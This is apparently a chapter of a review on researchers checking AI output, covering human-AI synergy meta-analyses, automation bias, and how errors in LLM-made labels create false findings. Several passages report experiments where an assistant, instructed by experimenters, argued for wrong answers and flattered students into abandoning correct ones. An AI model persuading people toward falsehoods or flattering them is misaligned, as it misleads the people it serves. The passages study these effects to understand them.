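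The results also depended on the kind of task. For decisions, where people chose among options or gave a number, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27, 95% interval −0.44 to −0.10). For creation tasks, such as writing text, the estimate was positive but uncertain (*g* = 0.19, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.48) because only 34 of the 370 effects concerned creation. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, which is some reason to expect better results from creation, but it does not establish that the combination outperforms the better of the two there. In one creation experiment, summaries scored 5.8 out of 7 when people wrote them alone, 4.7 when the AI wrote them, and 5.5 when people edited the AI's drafts.

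Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, so that people and the AI did different parts. In one, an AI classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Three experiments are too few to support a general claim, but dividing the work this way avoids asking the less accurate party to overrule the more accurate one.

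Most of these experiments tested older systems, from before researchers began using large language models widely, and 65 of the 370 effects came from experiments in which the researchers simulated the AI. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular task. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished and that the 0.64 estimate is too high.

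### Would people do better if they could learn?

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case.

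The synergy estimate was 0.12 in studies with such feedback and −0.17 in studies without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The evidence that feedback made a difference was weak, at about 2.4 to 1. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.3, though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

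Explanations may well be more useful to people who can find out whether earlier ones led to right answers, but none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Experimenters who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or more motivated participants. Only 24 effects came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that vary the opportunity to learn are needed to show that feedback is the cause.

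Researchers rarely get feedback on whether their judgments were right. A historian who attributes an unsigned letter may never learn who wrote it. She could get such feedback by first judging letters whose authors are known and checking how she and the AI did, provided that those letters resemble the unsigned ones.

### Newer systems

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

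The second result rests on much less evidence, since only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI was stronger than the people, and arrangements that divided the work did better on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though they made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. The analysis treats these comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in many ways.

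The pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, at least in peer-reviewed experiments. Whether it holds for the newest models is less certain, because peer review takes time and published experiments often test systems that are a generation or more behind.

*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of the problem it studies, because AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from another company, checked the numbers extracted from another 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that agent missed nothing, a sample of 30 papers without errors is consistent with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. That many random errors probably wouldn't change the pooled averages much. The averages would be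 less reliable if the agents had made the same kind of mistake throughout, for example by misreading which group had used the AI.

### From decisions to conclusions

An experiment on 100 letters yields 100 scored answers, but a historian who uses those letters to argue that the author changed his mind about slavery reaches one conclusion. She may be right with 24 letters misattributed or wrong with only two, depending on which letters they are, as with the manifesto sentences. An average over single decisions doesn't show which ones were wrong.

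To study conclusions directly, experimenters would have to randomly assign whole research projects to be done with or without AI. Suppose people working alone reach the right conclusion in 70% of projects and people with AI do so in 80%. An experiment would need about 290 projects in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Someone would also have to know the right conclusion to each project, but research usually addresses questions whose answers are not yet known. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having people reproduce published results or analyse simulated data with a known answer, but that leaves out choosing the question, which is part of research.

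Researchers can also do things that most experiments don't allow. The historian can leave out a doubtful letter, look for another source or decide that the evidence is too weak to publish. An experiment that requires an answer for every item won't measure the benefit of an AI that prompts her to stop and look further, or the harm of one that makes her so confident that she doesn't.

Experiments that score each person separately also don't show what happens when many researchers use the same AI. Historians working without AI may misjudge different letters, so a second historian has a good chance of exposing the first one's errors. But 16 of the historian's 24 errors with the AI came from the AI itself. A colleague who repeated her study with the same system would start from the same 20 wrong answers and might well accept many of the ones she accepted. Other historians could then mistake the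 agreement between the two studies for independent confirmation.

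## Why people miss errors in AI output

In an experiment on how people check datasets that AI makes from published articles, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planted errors. One involved an article about the capercaillie, a threatened grouse that lives in Scotland. Under "main finding", the dataset listed a 35% rise in breeding success from giving the birds' predators other food. The article reports that nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%.

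To catch a figure that an AI has misreported from an article, a checker has to open the article, find the right passage, notice that the figures don't match and reject the AI's answer. People can fail at any of these steps, and they have usually read the AI's answer before they start.

### Seeing the answer first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *anchoring effect* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A checker who has just read "35%" may feel that the figure sounds about right without having decided to trust the AI.

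Seeing an AI's wrong answer, even without an explanation, can make people much more likely to answer wrongly themselves. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Participants judged some items alone and others after seeing a verdict from GPT-4, now an old model, which was right 80% of the time. On items where the AI was wrong, the lay people answered wrongly 54% of the time alone and 76% when they saw its verdict. The tutors' figures were 52% and 66%.

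Chen and colleagues count all the wrong answers in these cases as over-reliance, but people would have made many of the same mistakes without the AI. The harm from the advice is the increase in errors, about 22 percentage points for the lay people and 14 for the tutors.

The experiment cannot separate anchoring from a deliberate choice to follow an AI that is usually right. The difference matters because a warning about the AI's mistakes might make people less willing to defer to it but would probably do less to reduce anchoring.

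### Deciding whether to look further

A checker with hundreds of rows can't give each one full attention. In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance on automation as a problem of attention. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review, people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. But according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task, perhaps because its output is hard to verify. The evidence on time pressure is mixed.

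People also check less when checking is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. This can be sensible. If checking a row takes as long as filling it in, the AI saves no time, so a researcher who uses it to save time has a reason to skip the check. But the effort needed to check a row is a poor guide to whether the row is right.

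People also see less reason to check AI output when they expect few errors, and they seem to start out trusting the AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The experimenters told the model which answer to argue for.

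In the third experiment, with 420 psychology students, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth question, it always argued for the wrong answer. The student had already answered this question correctly, with more confidence than any other (95% on average). The percentages below show how many students the assistant persuaded in conversation.

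| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad assistant. Nearly half of those without that feedback gave up a correct answer they were sure of because of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.) Unlike an ordinary assistant, this one was instructed to mislead, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary assistant would talk a researcher out of a correct answer. But the experimenters assigned feedback at random, so the evidence that feedback helps people learn when to distrust an AI is clearer here than in the studies Berger and colleagues reexamined.

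Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. If 2% of the rows in a table are wrong, a checker has to open about 50 articles to find each error. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues described a low-prevalence effect in visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Checking a table differs from searching an image, but the checker may similarly grow tired or stop expecting to find anything.

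*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of how the expected error rate affects checking, although the reviewers appear to have been AI models. Errors were present in 30% of drafts. When reviewers were told the figure was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true figure, they looked something up in every review. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an estimated 135 minutes of later work, because a wrong number reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Human reviewers might respond less strongly, but they have the same reason to check less when they think errors are rare.

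### Comparing the answer with the evidence

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use software-checking tools, distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automated system didn't flag. Missing information is particularly hard to spot. If an article names three threats to the capercaillie and the AI lists only two of them, everything in the AI's answer will match the article, and the checker has to read further to find the third.

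Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar difficulty with AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed all involved deleted information.

Material meant to help people check AI output can also omit the evidence they need. Irons and colleagues gave some participants three paragraphs from the article, which a program had selected by searching for words from the AI's answer and the column heading. If the answer is wrong, such a search may return paragraphs that resemble the answer and miss the one that contradicts it.

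People may also miss errors because they check the wrong thing. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts verify data analyses done by AI. The analysts first checked what the AI had done, then considered whether the result made sense once something looked wrong. This saves effort, but if a wrong result looks plausible, they may never get to the second check.

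Fluent wording can make a wrong answer look plausible. In the third trust experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the assistant gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line stating that a wrong answer was correct. The assistant also gave reasons and sometimes flattered the student in the conversation, so fluency alone doesn't explain the difference.

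The students were sometimes more persuaded by true answers than by false ones. In the first two experiments, the opening questions were ones they had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. But on the last question, which they had been least sure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. Researchers may therefore be most easily misled when they ask an AI about something outside their own field.

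### Accepting or rejecting the answer

Someone who notices a possible error still has to decide whether it is one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. In signal detection theory, these rates give a *d′* of about 1.1, meaning the experts could tell errors from correct ratings fairly well, and a *c* of about 0.7, meaning they needed strong evidence before flagging a rating. They caught 55% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two.

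People may also suspect that an AI is wrong and still follow it. In the second trust experiment, 128 students received no feedback. Students whose assistant was always wrong rated it as incorrect more often than students whose assistant was always right, but the two assistants persuaded almost the same share of students on the last question (89% and 90%).

A checker who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right can leave that entry in the data blank. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit uncertainty when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. In research, this could lead checkers to enter wrong answers where they would otherwise have left visible gaps, and nobody reading the data could see the errors.

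### What to show the checker

Irons and colleagues tested whether different supporting material helps people catch errors. They asked 162 laypeople to judge 15 AI answers about three popular science articles, and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three retrieved paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but the groups made different mistakes. If *f* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then with 30% of answers wrong,

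acceptance rate − accuracy = 0.6*f* − 0.3

The published averages therefore imply approximately these rates:

| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 26% | 9% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33 | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 60% | 2% |

People who read the explanations almost never rejected correct answers, but they accepted most of the wrong ones. This problem is harder to see in overall accuracy when errors are rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and each group's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers had stayed the same, the explanation group would have been about 95% accurate and the full-article group about 90%. The explanation group would still have accepted 60% of the errors.

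Participants in the experiment believed that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify every answer. Explanations from a model that really checked the answers might have done less harm. The explanations made little difference to accuracy on single facts, such as the location of a study, but did harm with lists and summaries, which take more reading to verify.

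Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied the display in more detail. Online raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An assisting AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Ten groups of raters saw different parts of this output or had no AI help. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its verdict was right about 60% of the time.

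Showing raters search results with selected quotations, but not the AI's verdict, worked best. Where the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were 79% accurate, compared with 71% for those without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they were 64% accurate, compared with 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence therefore reduced under-reliance without causing over-reliance. This may be partly because the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

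Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the AI's confidence in these verdicts was at most 62%. Seeing the verdict alone did no clear harm. Another group saw AI arguments for both possible answers. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, and those raters may simply have ignored the arguments.

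Chen and colleagues also found that adding written reasoning to the AI's verdict made the tutors rely on the verdict more, whether it was right or wrong. Their error rate rose from 66% to 75% on items where the AI was wrong, and fell from 21% to 16% where it was right. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on either error rate. Both kinds of explanation made people take longer without clearly improving their accuracy, so they probably spent the extra time more on reading the explanation than on testing it.

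Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In the capercaillie example, a useful explanation would point to the sentence with the predation figures so that the checker could compare the numbers. A fluent paragraph about why feeding predators should help the birds would not help with that.

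Evidence without a verdict can also lead people to reject correct answers. In the dataset experiment, people with retrieved paragraphs did this more often than people with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes didn't contain enough to confirm the answers. Opening the article to resolve the doubt only takes time, but a researcher who deletes the row instead loses good data.

### Making the checker think first

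Another remedy is to make people reason about the question before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such measures, called *cognitive forcing functions*, reduced over-reliance. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. For the capercaillie row, deciding first would mean reading the article and filling in the cell oneself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

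Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried shorter prompts. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the plans. After reading the draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

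The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. The group with this prompt accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group with the what-if prompt, but no group differed clearly from the control group. In a model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of correctly judging a draft than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). The prompts had no clear effect on under-reliance. Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, although the group that received it had the highest rate of over-reliance.

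So the experiment gives little reason to prefer either prompt to no prompt. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding about deciding first, because these participants read and rated the draft before they saw the prompt.

### Whether expertise protects

*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, found that publications mentioned knowledge of the subject most often. Without it, researchers may accept plausible but flawed output. This view is reasonable, but the review collected publications' recommendations and did not test whether experts catch more errors.

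The experiments suggest that training can make people less willing to follow an AI without making them better at judging when to follow it. Averaged over the four displays with AI advice, the tutors in the praise experiment agreed with the AI on 82% of the items it got right and 70% of those it got wrong. For the lay people, the figures were 89% and 80%. Both groups had a *d′* of about 0.4, so they were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The lay people were more accurate overall because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

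However, these tutors were a weak test of expertise, because their average age was 22 and without the AI they did no better at the task than the lay people. A scientist who knows a subject much better than the public might be better at spotting bad advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more likely to follow correct advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether the cadets were better at noticing something the AI had missed.

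Jain and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The evidence display no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than those without help. Being better at the task did not protect raters from bad advice, possibly because they made more correct judgments that bad advice could change.

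The most direct evidence about researchers comes from peer review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that other controlled trials gave results similar to the low detection rate in the 2008 experiment, and that training reviewers helped little. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee a thorough check. But reviewing a whole manuscript is a broader task than comparing one number with its source, and researchers might do much better on the narrower task.

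### Whether regular use weakens the skill of checking

People who often use AI might become worse at finding its errors, but the available evidence is quite indirect. To test the idea directly, experimenters would have to assign researchers to work with or without AI for months and then count how many planted errors each group found.

In the experiment on thinking prompts, people who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to revise their first judgment of a draft (odds ratio 0.70). They may have become complacent, but they may also have judged the draft better the first time. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey collected self-reports only once, so it can't show that using AI caused a loss of skill.

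The practised raters are some evidence in the other direction. Many of them had probably worked with AI help in earlier rounds, and unaided accuracy still went up. But their job was to check claims, so they were exercising the skill in question. Less accurate raters may also have dropped out.

Lee and colleagues found that generative AI shifts people's effort from producing work toward verifying and integrating the AI's output. Researchers who have AI do the original work therefore get a different kind of practice. Someone who has extracted data from hundreds of papers knows that a crucial figure may be in a footnote and that a percentage may refer to only part of the sample. A student who has only checked finished tables may not know to check for either.

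## How errors in machine-made labels change findings

In the manifesto example, 11 wrong labels hid a real difference because they all affected the same party. Wrong labels can also make a difference appear where none exists.

### From a text to a regression

To label texts with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt, an instruction that names the categories, and gives it to the model with each text. A short program turns each reply into a number, such as 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile". The researcher then puts the numbers into a regression, as with the manifestos, and treats them as if they came from people who had read the texts.

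The researcher has to choose the model, the wording of the prompt, whether to include worked examples, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the replies vary at random. The researcher also has to decide what to do with a reply that contains no usable label. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure a social concept. Only four explained how the researchers turned replies into labels. In one of the 27, the researchers discarded posts that set off a content filter. If one group's posts set off the filter more often, discarding them changes the comparison between groups before the regression is run.

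### A false difference from labels that are 91% accurate

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people are more hostile on a video-game forum than on a cookery forum. She collects 2,000 comments from each, and 20% of the comments on both are actually hostile. Her model correctly labels 90% of the hostile comments on both forums. But it mislabels more of the harmless comments on the video-game forum as hostile, because gamers often playfully threaten their friends.

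| | Cookery forum | Gaming forum |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile comments | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Hostile comments that the model labels hostile | 360 (90% of 400) | 360 (90% of 400) |
| Harmless comments that the model labels hostile | 80 (5% of 1,600) | 192 (12% of 1,600) |
| All comments that the model labels hostile | 440 (22%) | 552 (27.6%) |

The labels are about 91% accurate, and they show a gap of 5.6 percentage points where none exists. In the regression, the odds that a comment is hostile are 1.35 times as high on the gaming forum (95% interval 1.17 to 1.56, p-value about 0.00004).

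Let *s* be the share of hostile comments that the model finds, *f* the share of harmless comments that it wrongly labels hostile, and π the true rate of hostility. Then

measured rate = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

If the model correctly labels the same share of true cases (*s*) in both groups, and wrongly labels the same share of non-cases as cases (*f*), the measured gap between the groups is on average (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a true gap of 10 points comes out on average as 8.5. Errors like these can hide a difference by shrinking it, but they tend not to create or reverse one as long as *s* is larger than *f*.

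Error rates that differ between the groups are called *differential misclassification*, and they can do both. Here *f* is seven points higher on the gaming forum and applies to the 80% of comments that are harmless, which produces the false gap of 5.6 points. If only 17% of the gaming comments were hostile, careful readers would find the gamers significantly less hostile than the cooks (p about 0.015). The model's labels would put the gamers at 25.3% and the cooks at 22%. That difference would also be significant, with about the same p-value, but in the wrong direction, which is called a Type S error.

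Collecting more comments makes this worse. With 200 comments from each forum, the same false gap would have a p-value of about 0.19, and the researcher would probably report no clear difference. With 2,000, the gap is no smaller, but its standard error is, so the gap looks like a real difference.

She would not see the problem from overall accuracy, because 91% is the average of 94% on one forum and 88% on the other. She would have to compare the errors between the forums. If she read 100 comments from each, she could expect to find about four harmless cookery comments and ten harmless gaming comments mislabelled, but that difference could easily be due to chance. She would need to read about 310 from each forum to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

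Some evidence suggests that real models make errors of this kind. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that prestige cues shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points. If one of the groups being compared has more prestige, errors like these will mostly affect one group. Camuffo and colleagues warn that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship.

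### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured how often machine-made labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with each set of machine labels. About half the hypotheses compared groups defined by information in the original data, such as the author's sex, and the rest compared texts with and without a certain word.

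Baumann and colleagues use the term *LLM hacking* for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of large language model (LLM), prompt or settings. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Although the name suggests intent, Baumann and colleagues also use it for wrong conclusions reached by accident.

The first column of figures below averages two rates of wrong conclusions from the machine labels, one for cases where the human labels showed a significant difference and one for cases where they did not. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

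| Labels from | Wrong conclusions | Invented a difference (Type I) | Missed a difference (Type II) | Reversed a difference (Type S) | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

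The larger models missed and reversed fewer differences than the smallest one, but they produced false differences just as often. Random labels rarely produce a false difference, because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced them about three times as often as random labels, which suggests that its errors were related to the groups, as in the forum example. Baumann and colleagues also simulated labels that were as accurate as the models' but had random errors. On several tasks, some models led to more wrong conclusions than the simulated labels did.

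Correct conclusions often came with the wrong effect size. When GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

Part of the one-in-three rate of wrong conclusions comes from treating 0.05 as a sharp line. If the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's, the result counts as a missed difference even though the two analyses nearly agree. When the p-value with human labels was just above 0.05, the models' false positive rate came close to 70%. However, wrong conclusions were also common far from the threshold, and borderline results can't explain the differences that were significant in the opposite direction.

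The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the gains from size were already shrinking. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' rate of wrong conclusions by 14 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, but did not rule them out. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are real. On one task, which concerned essays and the label "housewife", some combinations of model and prompt scored 0.93 out of 1 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time.

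The kind of task mattered more. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some models. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict how well the models would do, so people may agree easily on a label that a model systematically gets wrong.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see which factors predicted wrong conclusions. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation, so a researcher could not use them to tell whether a particular finding was wrong. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from closeness to the significance threshold and 8% from the F1 score. The style of the prompt (brief or detailed, with or without examples) accounted for less than 1%.

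The small figure for prompts means only that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. Rewording a particular prompt could still change the labels a great deal, and a researcher who wants a certain result can exploit that.

### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one combination of the models and prompts they had already tested would produce a given wrong conclusion. Where the human labels showed no difference, some combination produced a significant one for 94% of the hypotheses. Where the human labels showed a difference, some combination hid it for 98% and reversed it for 68%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses and hid a difference for 68%.

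These figures are high partly because a dishonest researcher can try so many sets of labels. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there are 90 or more to choose from. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false difference, at least one of the 90 would show one 99% of the time. Real sets of labels are not independent, but even so, high rates do not require especially bad models. For more than 96% of the hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt also gave the right conclusion, so a reader can't tell from one published result whether the researcher chose it honestly.

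A dishonest researcher could do something similar with human annotators, by rewriting their instructions until they produced the labels the researcher wanted, but would have to pay people to read everything again each time. A model can relabel thousands of texts cheaply, and the researcher can leave the unwanted labels out of the paper. The researcher can then run a single, standard regression on the chosen labels, so a reviewer who checks only whether the researcher picked among several regressions would find nothing wrong.

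Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model, prompt and settings in advance and report every combination they try. This helps only if the researcher has not already tried the combinations in private. To prevent that, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing in advance to a model that has not been released yet. The researchers tested the idea with seven configurations that had produced false results on an existing model. Six of the seven did not produce false results on the first eligible model released afterwards. Seven is a small sample, and the one configuration that still produced a false result shows that two models can share an error.

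### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Even honest researchers might also have got a different answer with another reasonable model or prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much uncertainty this adds. Most of the paper concerns judge models, which score the answers of other models, but marking an answer "safe" or "unsafe" is much the same task as marking a comment "hostile" or "harmless".

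Messing had several judges score the same items with several prompts, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each source contributed to the uncertainty of the average score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average is

variance ≈ σ²(items) / *N* + σ²(prompts) / *V* + σ²(judges) / *M*

where *N*, *V* and *M* are the numbers of items, prompts and judges. A confidence interval normally includes only the first term. Adding items shrinks that term, but does nothing to the other two.

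On 141 answers from a safety test, differences between the three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Across the tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so honest confidence intervals would have been two to three times as wide. (MLCommons, which publishes the safety test, paid Messing's salary for this work.)

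As with the forum comments, the same error in the intervals became more serious with more data. Messing computed 95% intervals from comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, using one judge and one prompt. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average across all judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from one judge and one prompt.

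Ordinary changes in prompt wording made little difference on a multiple-choice test either. Four versions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies got cut off. If Messing had counted those replies as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance, rather than about 3% with the faulty version excluded. A researcher who never reads the raw replies could mistake this kind of failure for an effect of wording.

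Averaging several judges and prompts helps. On the chatbot comparisons, it raised agreement with human voters from 67% to 72.5%. But averaging can't remove an error that the models share. If three models all mistake gamers' jokes for threats, their average will show the same false gap as one of them, and the small spread between models will make that gap look reliable. Disagreement between models is probably more useful for choosing which texts a person should read. On propaganda labels, Messing found that variation between configurations predicted errors, as measured against the consensus of nine human annotators.

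### When annotators see the AI's labels

One safeguard is to have people review the machine's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines. For each quote, workers chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers labelled the quotes alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, both old models now.

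GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Workers without them spent 54 seconds on a quote, and workers with them spent 66 to 79 seconds, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for the difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

Their labels changed considerably:

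| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes with the label "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The last two rows are for suggestions shown as plain text.)

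The final row shows how the suggestions could alter a conclusion. The label "basing decisions on data" marks one of the personal reasons people gave for their decisions about vaccination. A public health researcher using the unaided labels would report that people in these conversations rarely mentioned this reason, but with the assisted labels it ties for the second most common personal reason.

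Using five people did not remove the influence of the suggested labels, because a majority vote can amplify it. Suppose each person, judging independently, has a 45% chance of choosing the suggested label without seeing the suggestion and a 70% chance after seeing it. The majority would then choose that label 41% of the time without the suggestion and 84% of the time with it.

The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task was subjective, the workers were not experts, and unaided workers often disagreed with each other. Some suggestions may have included a theme that people had missed. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) makes the general point that a model can agree more with human labels without getting any closer to the truth.

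GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although it had not changed any of its labels. The rise is not evidence that it labelled the quotes well, because its labels had influenced the standard used to score it.

A simpler example shows how human review can bias a gold standard. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-way labels right. Reviewers look at its labels, keep the 80 correct ones and fix ten of the 20 wrong ones, so 90% of the reviewed labels are correct. But if the researcher grades the model against these labels, it appears to be 90% accurate rather than 80%, because the ten errors the reviewers missed count as correct. The model's apparent accuracy rises with each error the reviewers miss, and it would reach 100% if they accepted every label.

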